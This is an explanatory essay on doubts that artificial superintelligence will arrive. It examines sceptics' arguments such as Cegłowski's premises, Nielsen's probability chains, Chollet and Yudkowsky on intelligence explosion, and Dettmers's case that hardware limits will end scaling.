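# Doubts that artificial superintelligence will arrive, and the case for working on human-AI interaction instead

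## What superintelligence means and what its doubters claim

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems expect it within years, and some members of the US Congress want to ban it. A number of engineers and company founders think the expectation has little basis. Many of these doubters build AI for a living, and few think it is useless. They would rather put the effort into how people and AI systems work together.

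### The terms

In 1965, long before current AI systems, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. He called the resulting feedback loop, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates, an "intelligence explosion." Much of the present dispute goes back to that inference. Good did not think such a machine was imminent. He wrote that it would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big" and others had built on a small scale.

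The modern definition comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He left open what the intellect runs on and whether it has experiences, but he required it to be broad. He did not count a company or the whole scientific community as a superintelligence, because although each can do things that no single person can, each does badly at much that a person does easily. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By the same test, a program that outdoes every living mathematician but cannot run a shop is not an ASI.

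In 2026 the phrase took on a looser meaning in the United States. President Trump says "Super Intelligence" where others say "AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes, and a White House order is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Neither shows whether ASI in Bostrom's sense is near.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It is roughly a system that can do everything a capable human can, but definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they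 measure with the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) collected these definitions and rejected all of them, arguing that humans are not general in the first place. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with ordinary chess programs. Hassabis has replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. This dispute matters little for ASI, which is defined only by comparison with people. If the limits of human ability are as low as the chess example suggests, they should be easier to surpass.

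Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai and now runs the company Answer.AI, built an early one. In the interview *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (March 2026), Howard described training a network overnight on one gaming graphics card to predict the next word of Wikipedia, then training it for about another hour on film reviews. The network then beat specialised programs at telling positive reviews from negative ones. His hunch was that a network cannot predict text well unless it learns something about what the text describes. On this view, to complete a sentence about the US president of 1956, it must have learned that presidents exist.

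A model's training distribution is the range of situations its training data covers. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), in training or in use. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or command line, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

Researchers often compare agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes.

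Human-AI interaction means both the ways a person directs, inspects, corrects and learns from an AI system while working, and the design of those exchanges. It usually aims for augmentation, which means using a machine to extend what a person can do rather than to do the task without them.

### Five doubts that people run together

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate over AGI into "transformationalists", who expect it to remake society, and "skeptics", whom they call the more eclectic group. Eclectic is putting it mildly. People who pass for sceptics about superintelligence make at least five different claims:

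- ASI is impossible.
- Present methods will not produce it.
- It will not come soon.
- There is no positive reason to expect it.
- Whether it comes should not decide what we build.

The claim that ASI is impossible is hard to defend, although only an actual ASI would refute it outright. Brains are physical systems that produce human intelligence, and chess programs show that machines can exceed human performance in at least one field. Anyone who calls ASI impossible therefore has to explain why machines can surpass people in individual fields but never in nearly all fields at once.

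Doubt about present methods is more common among practitioners (people who build AI systems, build software with them, or founded companies that do either). Someone with this doubt may well expect ASI to arrive by another route, and may be working on that route. An ASI with an LLM at its core would prove them wrong. But it is unclear what counts as a present method, because engineers keep adding tools, memory and answer-checking programs to LLMs. If a doubter responds to each success by saying the system was no longer really an LLM, no result can disprove the view. The view becomes testable once the doubter names in advance something that LLMs will not do. Howard names software design that goes beyond copying what is in the training distribution, though judges would still have to agree on what counts as a copy.

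The claim that superintelligence will not arrive soon needs a date, because without one it can't be shown to be right or wrong. In 1998 Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, so by 2034 everyone will know whether he was right.

The claim that there is no positive reason to expect ASI is about today's evidence. One sound argument for expecting ASI would refute it, even if ASI never came. That argument might rest on a trend that has held for years in the right measure, or on data showing that AI speeds up its own development enough to keep the process going. The arrival of ASI would not strictly refute the claim, because a badly grounded guess can come true, but the claim would no longer matter in practice. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes this claim. He complains that almost all believers, if pushed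 long enough, fall back on Good's idea that a slightly smarter machine will build a smarter one.

Howard's claim is narrower than Newport's because it is only about LLMs and software engineering. When he says "There's no theoretical reason to believe that you'll ever be able to", he is talking about handing an LLM a piece of software that is more than a copy.

The remaining claim is advice not to let the question of whether ASI will arrive decide what we build. To refute it, an opponent would have to show both that the best work to do now depends on whether ASI is coming and that ASI is likely enough for the difference to matter. The advice would be poor if, for example, tools for people and AI working together became worthless within three years because the AI did better alone. Howard makes a similar "even if" argument about political power. He did not want to argue over whether AI will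 become very powerful, "because that's speculative", and held that even a very powerful AI should not be controlled by one company or one government.

If ASI is impossible, then present methods will not produce it and it will not come soon, but none of the weaker claims implies that ASI is impossible. All five claims are separate from the question of whether AI is dangerous. For example, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, as Mounk's guest in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, thinks that something like AGI may already exist but calls the risk of AI wiping out humanity "made-up".

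Fisher and Severini trace the whole disagreement to nontechnical questions: whether intelligence needs biology, over what time span predictions make sense, and whether technology keeps accelerating or levels off. This fits the dispute about impossibility well, but it fits the doubts about LLMs less well because researchers now measure LLMs' abilities every few months.

### Who holds which

| Person | Occupation | Date of statement | Closest claim |
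|---|---|---|---|
| Maciej Cegłowski | Programmer, founder of the bookmarking service Pinboard | 2016 | No positive reason to expect ASI |
| Kevin Kelly | Writer, founding executive editor of *Wired* | 2017 | No positive reason; close to "impossible", since he denies that intelligence is a single scale |
| François Chollet | Engineer, creator of the Keras software library, co-founder of the AI laboratory Ndea | 2017; founded Ndea in 2025 | Present methods will not produce it; no intelligence explosion |
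| Tim Dettmers | Researcher in efficient AI computing, Carnegie Mellon University | December 2025 | Present methods will not produce it, because hardware is running out of room |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of the chip company Nvidia | January 2026 | Not soon; and not worth wanting |
| Yann LeCun | Professor at New York University, founder of the AI company AMI Labs | February 2026 | Present methods will not produce it |
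| Jeremy Howard | Co-founder of fast.ai, head of Answer.AI | March and June 2026 | No positive reason, as regards LLMs; should not decide what we build |

The two oldest statements, Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) and Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), predate the LLMs now under debate. They respond to Good's and Bostrom's reasoning and are best judged as replies to it. Dettmers wrote *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) with current models and chips in mind. Its title is the most direct denial in the group, although it concerns AGI rather than superintelligence.

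Several of the others are less clearly doubters than their reputations suggest. Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible, but eight years later he helped found a laboratory to build AGI by adding other methods to deep learning. LeCun co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which replaces the goal of AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence": AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot. That goal is close to ASI. LeCun's disagreement is about how to reach it, and he thinks the way is through systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it.

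In TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, Huang says he sees no researcher with "any reasonable ability to create god AI", by which he meant an AI with a comprehensive grasp of human language, molecules, proteins and physics. Bostrom's definition requires less, because a system can be far better than the best human at physics without having mastered it. So even if Huang is right about god AI, researchers may still be able to create ASI.

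Howard has shifted at least his emphasis. In March he set aside the question of very powerful AI as speculative. In a thread that Willison (2026) reposted on 10 June, he discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and argued against slowing it down: "I think we should open it up and democratize it as much as possible". He did not say there that he expects superintelligence, but wanting to democratise the process suggests he thinks something could come of it.

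### The forecasters, and the builders who agree with them

The replies come mainly from people who publish dated or probabilistic predictions of AI capability, and from the groups that supply their data. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes detailed scenarios and revises its dates as evidence comes in. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, describes how AI that speeds up AI research might lead to ASI within a few years. The sequel, *AI 2040*, takes its title from the plan it favours, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until that year. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, accepts that ASI could come fairly soon but finds the economics of that scenario absurd, with real growth of 50 percent in 2032 and employment eventually falling to 12 percent.

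Forethought, a research group in Oxford, publishes papers on whether an intelligence explosion could happen, how fast it might be and how to prepare for it. Epoch AI compiles data on computing power, models and test results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the time horizons. Epoch AI and METR mostly publish measurements, which other people extrapolate, so a doubter can accept all of METR's figures and still reject a forecast based on them.

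AI practitioners are divided over whether superintelligence will arrive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom Fisher and Severini quote, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders tend to take AGI for science fiction or marketing, while engineers at the big companies pursue it "as an entirely serious goal". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" (Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*).

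Nearly everyone here has money or standing at stake. Howard sells Solveit, a product based on the idea that people should work closely with AI in small steps. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that LLMs are not enough. Huang has called exaggerated fear "extremely hurtful" to the industry, and regulation driven by that fear could cost Nvidia sales, but a race to build ASI also increases demand for its chips, so he has incentives in both directions. The laboratories that expect ASI raise enormous sums based on that expectation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini also quote, accuses some chief executives of talking up the danger so that regulation will shut out their competitors. The forecasting groups are funded mostly by donations, a fair share of them from people who already worry about AI, and OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics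 problems for testing models.

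## The argument that there is no positive reason to expect superintelligence

The doubters' most modest argument is that people who forecast ASI have to supply the evidence for it. Such a forecast rests on several premises that all need support, so a doubter only has to decline to accept one of them.

Newport illustrates this with a hypothetical speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expects such an animal, and would laugh if the speaker replied that genetics is moving fast. Newport thinks people discussing superintelligence skip the same question. In his account, people who worried about AI in the 2000s asked what would happen if a rogue AI existed. After ChatGPT came out, they began asking what would happen when one existed, though no new argument justified the change.

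### The premises

In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski lists six premises that Bostrom's case for a dangerous intelligence explosion needs:

- Thinking minds exist, so intelligence is possible.
- The brain is ordinary matter, so in principle engineers could reproduce what it does.
- Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
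- An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself without years of relearning.
- Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself repeatedly.

Cegłowski mostly accepts the early premises. He offers a good analogy for the third: someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could outrun a cheetah. A motorcycle can, but evolution has no direct path to one. He adds, however, that human intelligence might be a trade-off, in which case some other defect would cripple a much smarter mind.

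Most of Cegłowski's objections concern the last two premises. Children need years of contact with the world and other people before they can reason well, and an AI might too. Intelligence need not bring ambition, since the smartest person he ever met spent his time playing World of Warcraft. And nobody can become a better neurosurgeon by finding the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operating on it. He thought neural networks were similar, because engineers could improve them only by retraining them on more data.

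These are objections to a fast intelligence explosion driven by the AI itself. If the last two premises fail, people can still improve AI more slowly until it surpasses human intelligence. This does not require the AI to want anything, because companies already want to improve it. Cegłowski's remark that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier is even less relevant, since it concerns how much power a superior intelligence would have over others.

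In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium, Kelly rejects five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. He concedes they might come true later, but says no evidence supports them so far. Most of the assumptions are stronger than ASI in Bostrom's sense requires.

| Assumption | Kelly's objection | What ASI requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI is getting smarter at an exponential rate | Only the resources going in grow exponentially | Continued improvement, at any rate |
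| We will make AI general-purpose, like our own minds | Human minds are specialised, and every design has trade-offs | Superiority in practically every field |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Only something like brain tissue would think quite like us in real time | Better results, by any way of thinking |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | Physical quantities are finite, and we may be near the limit | A limit well above the best humans |
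| Superintelligence would solve most of our problems | Many problems need experiments as well as thought | Nothing, since this concerns its effects |

On the first assumption, Kelly asked AI experts for evidence of exponential gains in performance and got none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that each level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last, so ability rises at a steady pace. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But steady progress also reaches human level eventually, and Kurzweil was comfortable with his own predicted date of 2029 for that. METR's time horizons, introduced after Kelly wrote, are one measure of the kind he was looking for.

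Kelly bases his argument about silicon on the Church-Turing hypothesis. In his version, all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time. Real computers have neither, so he infers that a mind on very different hardware will think differently from ours. Someone who predicts superintelligence can accept this inference, and Kelly considers the strangeness of machine minds their main asset.

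### What happens when the premises are multiplied

If a forecast needs five independent premises and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The forecast is then probably false, even though each premise is likely. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, the result is about 0.77. Few people could say whether their confidence in a premise such as "no physical law caps intelligence near the human level" is 0.8 or 0.95, yet that difference can determine whether they should consider the forecast likely.

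Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold, which tends to raise the later figures. For example, if engineers build an AI as capable as a person, that will be evidence that hardware is adequate and that intelligence is less mysterious than it looked. A doubter who estimates each premise separately from today's evidence and multiplies the results will probably get too low an answer.

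Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, did the calculation with conditional probabilities. He took three steps from a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than humans. C is that the world becomes unrecognisable as a result. Since C needs B and B needs A,

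p(C) = p(C given B) × p(B given A) × p(A).

Nielsen did not argue for particular values, only for the ranges that a reasonable person might choose from.

| Probability | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three steps | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| A and B only | 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

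The bottom row, which is not in Nielsen's post, is the relevant one here because A and B together already give superintelligence. He rules out extreme values because he thinks nobody understands brains or machine intelligence well enough to justify them. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100 percent certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He argues that putting p(A) at 0.01 would require a deep insight into how human thought differs from computation, and he doubts that anyone has one.

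That is a fair demand, but the ranges depend heavily on how many steps one divides the event into. With five steps and the same floor of 0.1 for each, the lowest "reasonable" answer would drop to one in 100,000. Nielsen's calculation is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for estimating a probability to plan with.

Multiplying the probabilities along one chain of premises also ignores the possibility of other routes to superintelligence. LLMs might get there with more training. If they fail, researchers might invent another method or copy the workings of the brain in software. If two independent routes each have a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67², or 0.55. A doubter can answer that the routes are not independent, because all of them need, for example, enough computing power. Suppose the two routes share two of their five premises,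 and every premise still has a probability of 0.8. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 0.64 × (1 − 0.488²), or 0.49. In this example, the shared premises lower the probability by only about six percentage points, but they would lower it much more if one of them were very doubtful.

This arithmetic provides no evidence for its premises. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly but are not evidence that it will. Others restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that we could be one software insight away from an intelligence explosion. Thorstad also faults the philosopher David Chalmers for equating intelligence with the ability to design AI. A machine could become much better at designing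 AI while remaining poor at most other things.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

If Kelly is right about intelligence, "smarter than humans" has no meaning, so there is nothing to calculate. He objects to Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a line that runs from small animals up to geniuses. Zoologists have no agreed way to rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel on such a line. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is hopeless at much else. Kelly sees a mind as a bundle of abilities, each with its own range, and calculators and search engines already exceed us in some of them. He expects future AI to differ from human minds roughly as a fixed-wing aircraft differs from a bird, and he would call it "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

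Most of this is true, but it doesn't undermine the definition of ASI, which doesn't require combining a mind's abilities into a single score. A machine is superintelligent if it far exceeds the best human performance in practically every field. Even if nobody can rank a squirrel's intelligence against a gorilla's, a third mind could still outdo both of them at everything.

Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, develops a version of this reply. He agrees that a phrase like "10,000 IQ" is meaningless, but argues that machines have plenty of room to exceed us on the separate dimensions of intelligence. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a few at a time. A protein's shape depends on thousands of components that all affect one another, and decades of human effort with supercomputers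 did not solve the problem of predicting it, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did. Towell's explanation in terms of working memory is speculative, and AlphaFold is a very narrow program. Even so, Kelly needs to explain why machines could exceed us in some dimensions but not in nearly all.

Kelly argues that all engineering involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Kelly earlier called "smarter than humans" meaningless, but here he predicts that no single system will outdo us at everything, which evidence could refute.

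Trade-offs matter most when resources are fixed. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, but an AI company can add more computers. It can also put many specialised programs behind one interface, and if they work together quickly enough, they are effectively one system.

The record of recent models is mixed. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he says that AI systems remain worse than humans at almost everything and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". He also points out that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, began as a way to translate text but also works for generating images. Engineers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models proved useful in many other areas. We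 would not expect this if getting better at one thing made AI worse at others. Still, humans may keep a few important advantages after losing the rest.

### Whether intelligence can outgrow its surroundings

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argues that intelligence depends on a body and surroundings as well as a brain. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language and no writing. Chollet compares improving the brain without changing its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He adds that people with very high IQs don't take over the world, which suggests that something other than brainpower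 is holding them back. He expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI, but thinks a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build an AI smarter than itself.

Cegłowski had made a similar point a year earlier. He said that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make chips again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about ASI for decades, answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet had cited in claiming that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

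Yudkowsky replies that the world does not contain all possible problems in equal measure, and he illustrates this with coin flips. Someone who considers every sequence of flips equally likely will still give even odds on the next flip after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so after four heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of 1/6. The rule can estimate the bias of any coin, but it doesn't account for order. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, its estimate for heads settles at one third, whereas a person would notice the pattern. Each of these predictors works in a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before, and in a perfectly random world none of them does much worse than guessing. "General" can therefore mean something useful without meaning "good at every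 conceivable problem".

On culture, Yudkowsky's main example is the board game Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from neither, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no reason why something similar could not happen in reasoning or science.

The example is less decisive than he makes it sound. AlphaGo Zero did have an environment. The rules of Go fit inside a computer, each practice game takes little computing, and every game has a clear winner. A program that designs drugs eventually needs to test them in patients, and nobody can do that a million times overnight. Chollet was right that a mind needs surroundings to learn from, but he did not show that this learning must be slow. Its speed will vary a great deal from one field to another.

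Yudkowsky's better argument, about high-IQ people, is that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so the differences among them are little evidence of what other designs could do. The smartest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no primate could reach the Moon. Anyone who argues that minds far beyond ours are impossible has to explain why the same argument does not also rule out humans. Chollet's arguments from body, culture and environment apply to chimpanzees as much as to us, yet the gap between the species is enormous.

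He also doubts that a civilisation must always outthink an individual, because adding more people adds less thinking than one might expect. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum with the help of four chess masters.

Yudkowsky said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. His chimpanzee comparison shows that intelligence far above ours is possible, but not that anyone will build it. Chollet was mostly arguing against the idea of a mind that grows without limit in isolation, and ASI requires neither unlimited growth nor isolation. Current AI systems learn from an enormous share of civilisation's written record and can use many of its tools, so if intelligence resides in our culture, they have access to much of it. Chollet also claimed that science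 and other self-improving systems advance only at a linear pace, but that claim depends on measurements of AI research that nobody had in 2017.

His position has changed since then. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, called for a definition of intelligence that would let researchers compare AI systems with each other and with humans. In a more recent post that Towell quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can apply to new situations. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where past some point there is little left to gain. He thinks humans are already near that point, and that people can get most of machines' advantages in speed and memory from tools. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he thinks the era of simply making models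 bigger is over and expects systems that adapt to new problems by themselves.

So Chollet no longer offers much support for the view that human-level AI is out of reach. Even if his limit on efficiency exists, it would not rule out ASI, because ASI is defined by what a system can do, regardless of how much experience it needed to learn it. A system that learned as efficiently as a person but ran a thousand times faster, in a million copies that shared what they learned, could be far better than any human at practically everything.

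### From "no reason to expect it" to "expect it not to happen"

If the burden-of-proof argument works, it shows that nobody is justified in being confident that ASI is coming. Many people go on to conclude that it isn't coming, which requires a further argument.

Missing evidence counts against a claim when the evidence would probably have turned up by now if the claim were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you start at 50 percent for ASI within 20 years. You also think a clear sign would already be visible in 90 percent of the cases where ASI is coming and in 20 percent of the cases where it is not. If you see no sign, your estimate should fall to 11 percent. But if the sign would be visible in only 30 percent of the cases where ASI is coming, your estimate should fall only to 47 percent. How much the lack of a sign matters therefore depends on how ASI would be reached. If LLMs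 were going to become superintelligent through steady improvement, that improvement should show up in measurements well beforehand. A method that nobody has invented yet would leave no trace today, so the lack of a sign is almost no evidence about whether such a method will produce ASI in the next 20 years.

A confident "no" is also sound when someone understands the obstacle. Cegłowski opens his talk with an example from 1945. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could trust because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for minds, and Cegłowski himself compares our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. He notes that physicists eventually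 did turn base metals into gold, as the alchemists had hoped to, although the gold was radioactive. A sceptic in 1680 would have been right that the alchemists had no good grounds for their hopes and that success would not come soon, but wrong to call making gold impossible.

Others argue from the track record of similar predictions. Cegłowski says that if people in robes came to your door and argued brilliantly that a UFO would arrive in two years, you should trust your experience of cults over their argument. In the comments under Newport's essay, one reader cites self-driving cars and fusion power, which were always supposed to arrive soon. Another cites nuclear weapons and gene editing, which people once considered impossible. Both lists are accurate, so the conclusion depends on which one ASI belongs to. A third commenter, a safety researcher who himself doubts that LLMs will become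 superintelligent, changes the Tyrannosaurus story to fit the facts. He says that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the animal, and the sceptics among them thought it would take 15 years instead of five, a talk on fences would be quite sensible. He thinks it is reasonable to put the chance of ASI within 20 years anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, but unreasonable to be 95 percent confident that it will take longer.

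His range is a judgement, like Nielsen's. But doubters can justify only agnosticism unless they can point to an expected sign that hasn't appeared or an obstacle that someone understands. An agnostic can't treat the probability as zero. People plan for a possible war over Taiwan without proof that there will be one.

"No change" is a forecast and needs a defence like any other, though doubters sometimes reply that it is the natural default. Anyone who chooses a career or drafts a law on the assumption that ASI will not exist in 2046 is implicitly assigning it a low probability. "No change" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI's abilities stay the same, but that would require progress to stop now, which hardly any doubter believes will happen. If it means that the pace of improvement stays the same, abilities will keep rising and could reach ASI.

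The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more careful about this than most. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he says that his framework for thinking about AI's effects holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example because AI starts to improve itself. This leaves open how likely a discontinuity is. His advice to build skills that complement AI, rather than try to get rich before skills lose their value, depends partly on that likelihood.

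The futurist Ramez Naam offers a specific reason for doubt, which readers can check and dispute. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. His estimate only concerns an explosion. The economist Noah Smith, who introduces Naam's post, is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all dimensions soon regardless. To argue that ASI itself is unlikely, a doubter has to name something that would also stop slower progress, as Dettmers does with hardware.

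## Whether computing hardware limits how far AI can go

Tim Dettmers expects AI to keep improving in small steps, but he thinks the limits of computer chips rule out AGI and superintelligence. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025, he argued that digital computing is close to its physical limits and that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained, which would put the end of scaling between December 2026 and December 2027. Dettmers has researched how to run neural networks with less hardware, and he says in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use findings from that research.

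### Moving data costs more than calculating

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one an addition or multiplication. Transistors, a chip's tiny switches, have shrunk so much that the calculations now take very few resources. But the chip still has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and Dettmers says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance.

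Dettmers's example is the cache, a small store on the chip for data that the processor will soon need. The L1, L2 and L3 caches all use the same technology, but L2 and L3 hold more than L1, so they take up more room, sit further from the arithmetic circuits and respond more slowly. Dettmers says designers already give almost all of a chip's area to memory. He says they could easily build a chip that does 10 exaflops (10 billion billion operations a second) but couldn't supply it with data fast enough to use it.

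Suppose a GPU can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and its main memory delivers 3 trillion bytes a second. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, the GPU has to do over 300 operations on every byte. An LLM writing a reply to one person does only about two operations with each parameter per word, and a parameter might take up one byte, so the circuits would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. If the GPU answers 170 people at once, it can use each parameter 170 times per delivery, and most of the waiting disappears. This is why Dettmers thinks large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users. In practice, the GPU also has to fetch a separate key-value cache for each user, which holds intermediate results from their conversation.

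He also thinks the transformer is "close to physically optimal". It alternates between processing each word's information locally and pooling information from distant words, the two things any useful computation has to do. Better pooling might still bring gains, but he expects them to shrink.

Dettmers compares chips to human brains, which he says could not be any bigger because a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough energy for both her own brain and her baby's. The comparison is weak because a company can connect more GPUs to more power stations. The company is limited by what it can afford and how quickly data can move between its chips.

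### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers claims that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that Nvidia has since relied on features it could add only once.

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit precision | Stores each number in fewer bits, so the chip moves less data and calculates faster but rounds more |
| Tensor Cores | Multiply whole blocks of numbers at once |
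| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacks memory chips beside the processor, so more data reaches it each second |
| Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA) | Copies blocks of data while the arithmetic circuits work on something else |

The date is approximate, since Nvidia's V100 of 2017 already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and HBM. Dettmers's argument is strongest on precision. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the data to a quarter, and even going down to a single bit could only cut it to a quarter once more. He expects further changes to be trade-offs, in which engineers save memory by calculating more slowly or use more memory to calculate faster.

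He accepts that HBM will still get faster and that manufacturers can join several small chips in one package, which wastes less silicon. Engineers can also improve the rack, a cabinet of GPUs wired together to act almost as one machine, but he thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

One could reply that hardware has always advanced through one-time improvements, and that customers see steady progress as long as engineers find a new one every two years. Dettmers needs to show that no more are coming, and he makes this case better for number formats than for memory or racks.

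### Why steady progress gets more expensive

According to Dettmers, steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because most new ideas only refine older ones. Physicists once made major discoveries alone, but now they build experiments that cost billions. He says experiments at the Large Hadron Collider's higher energies have mainly served to rule out theories.

For LLMs the claim has a mathematical form. A model in training assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next, and its loss is the average of −ln p, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss L fell with training compute C roughly as a power law,

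L = k × C^(−0.05),

where k is a constant. To multiply the loss by r, you have to multiply compute by r^(−20). A 10 percent fall therefore takes 0.9^(−20), or about 8 times the compute, and the next 10 percent takes another 8 times. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million times. Later researchers fitted different exponents and added a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

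Dettmers accepts that scaling works, but argues that it needs exponentially more operations for each step of steady progress. GPUs used to get exponentially cheaper per operation, so companies could pay for that progress with steadily rising budgets. If GPUs have stopped improving, budgets have to grow exponentially instead, and before long nobody can build what the next step requires.

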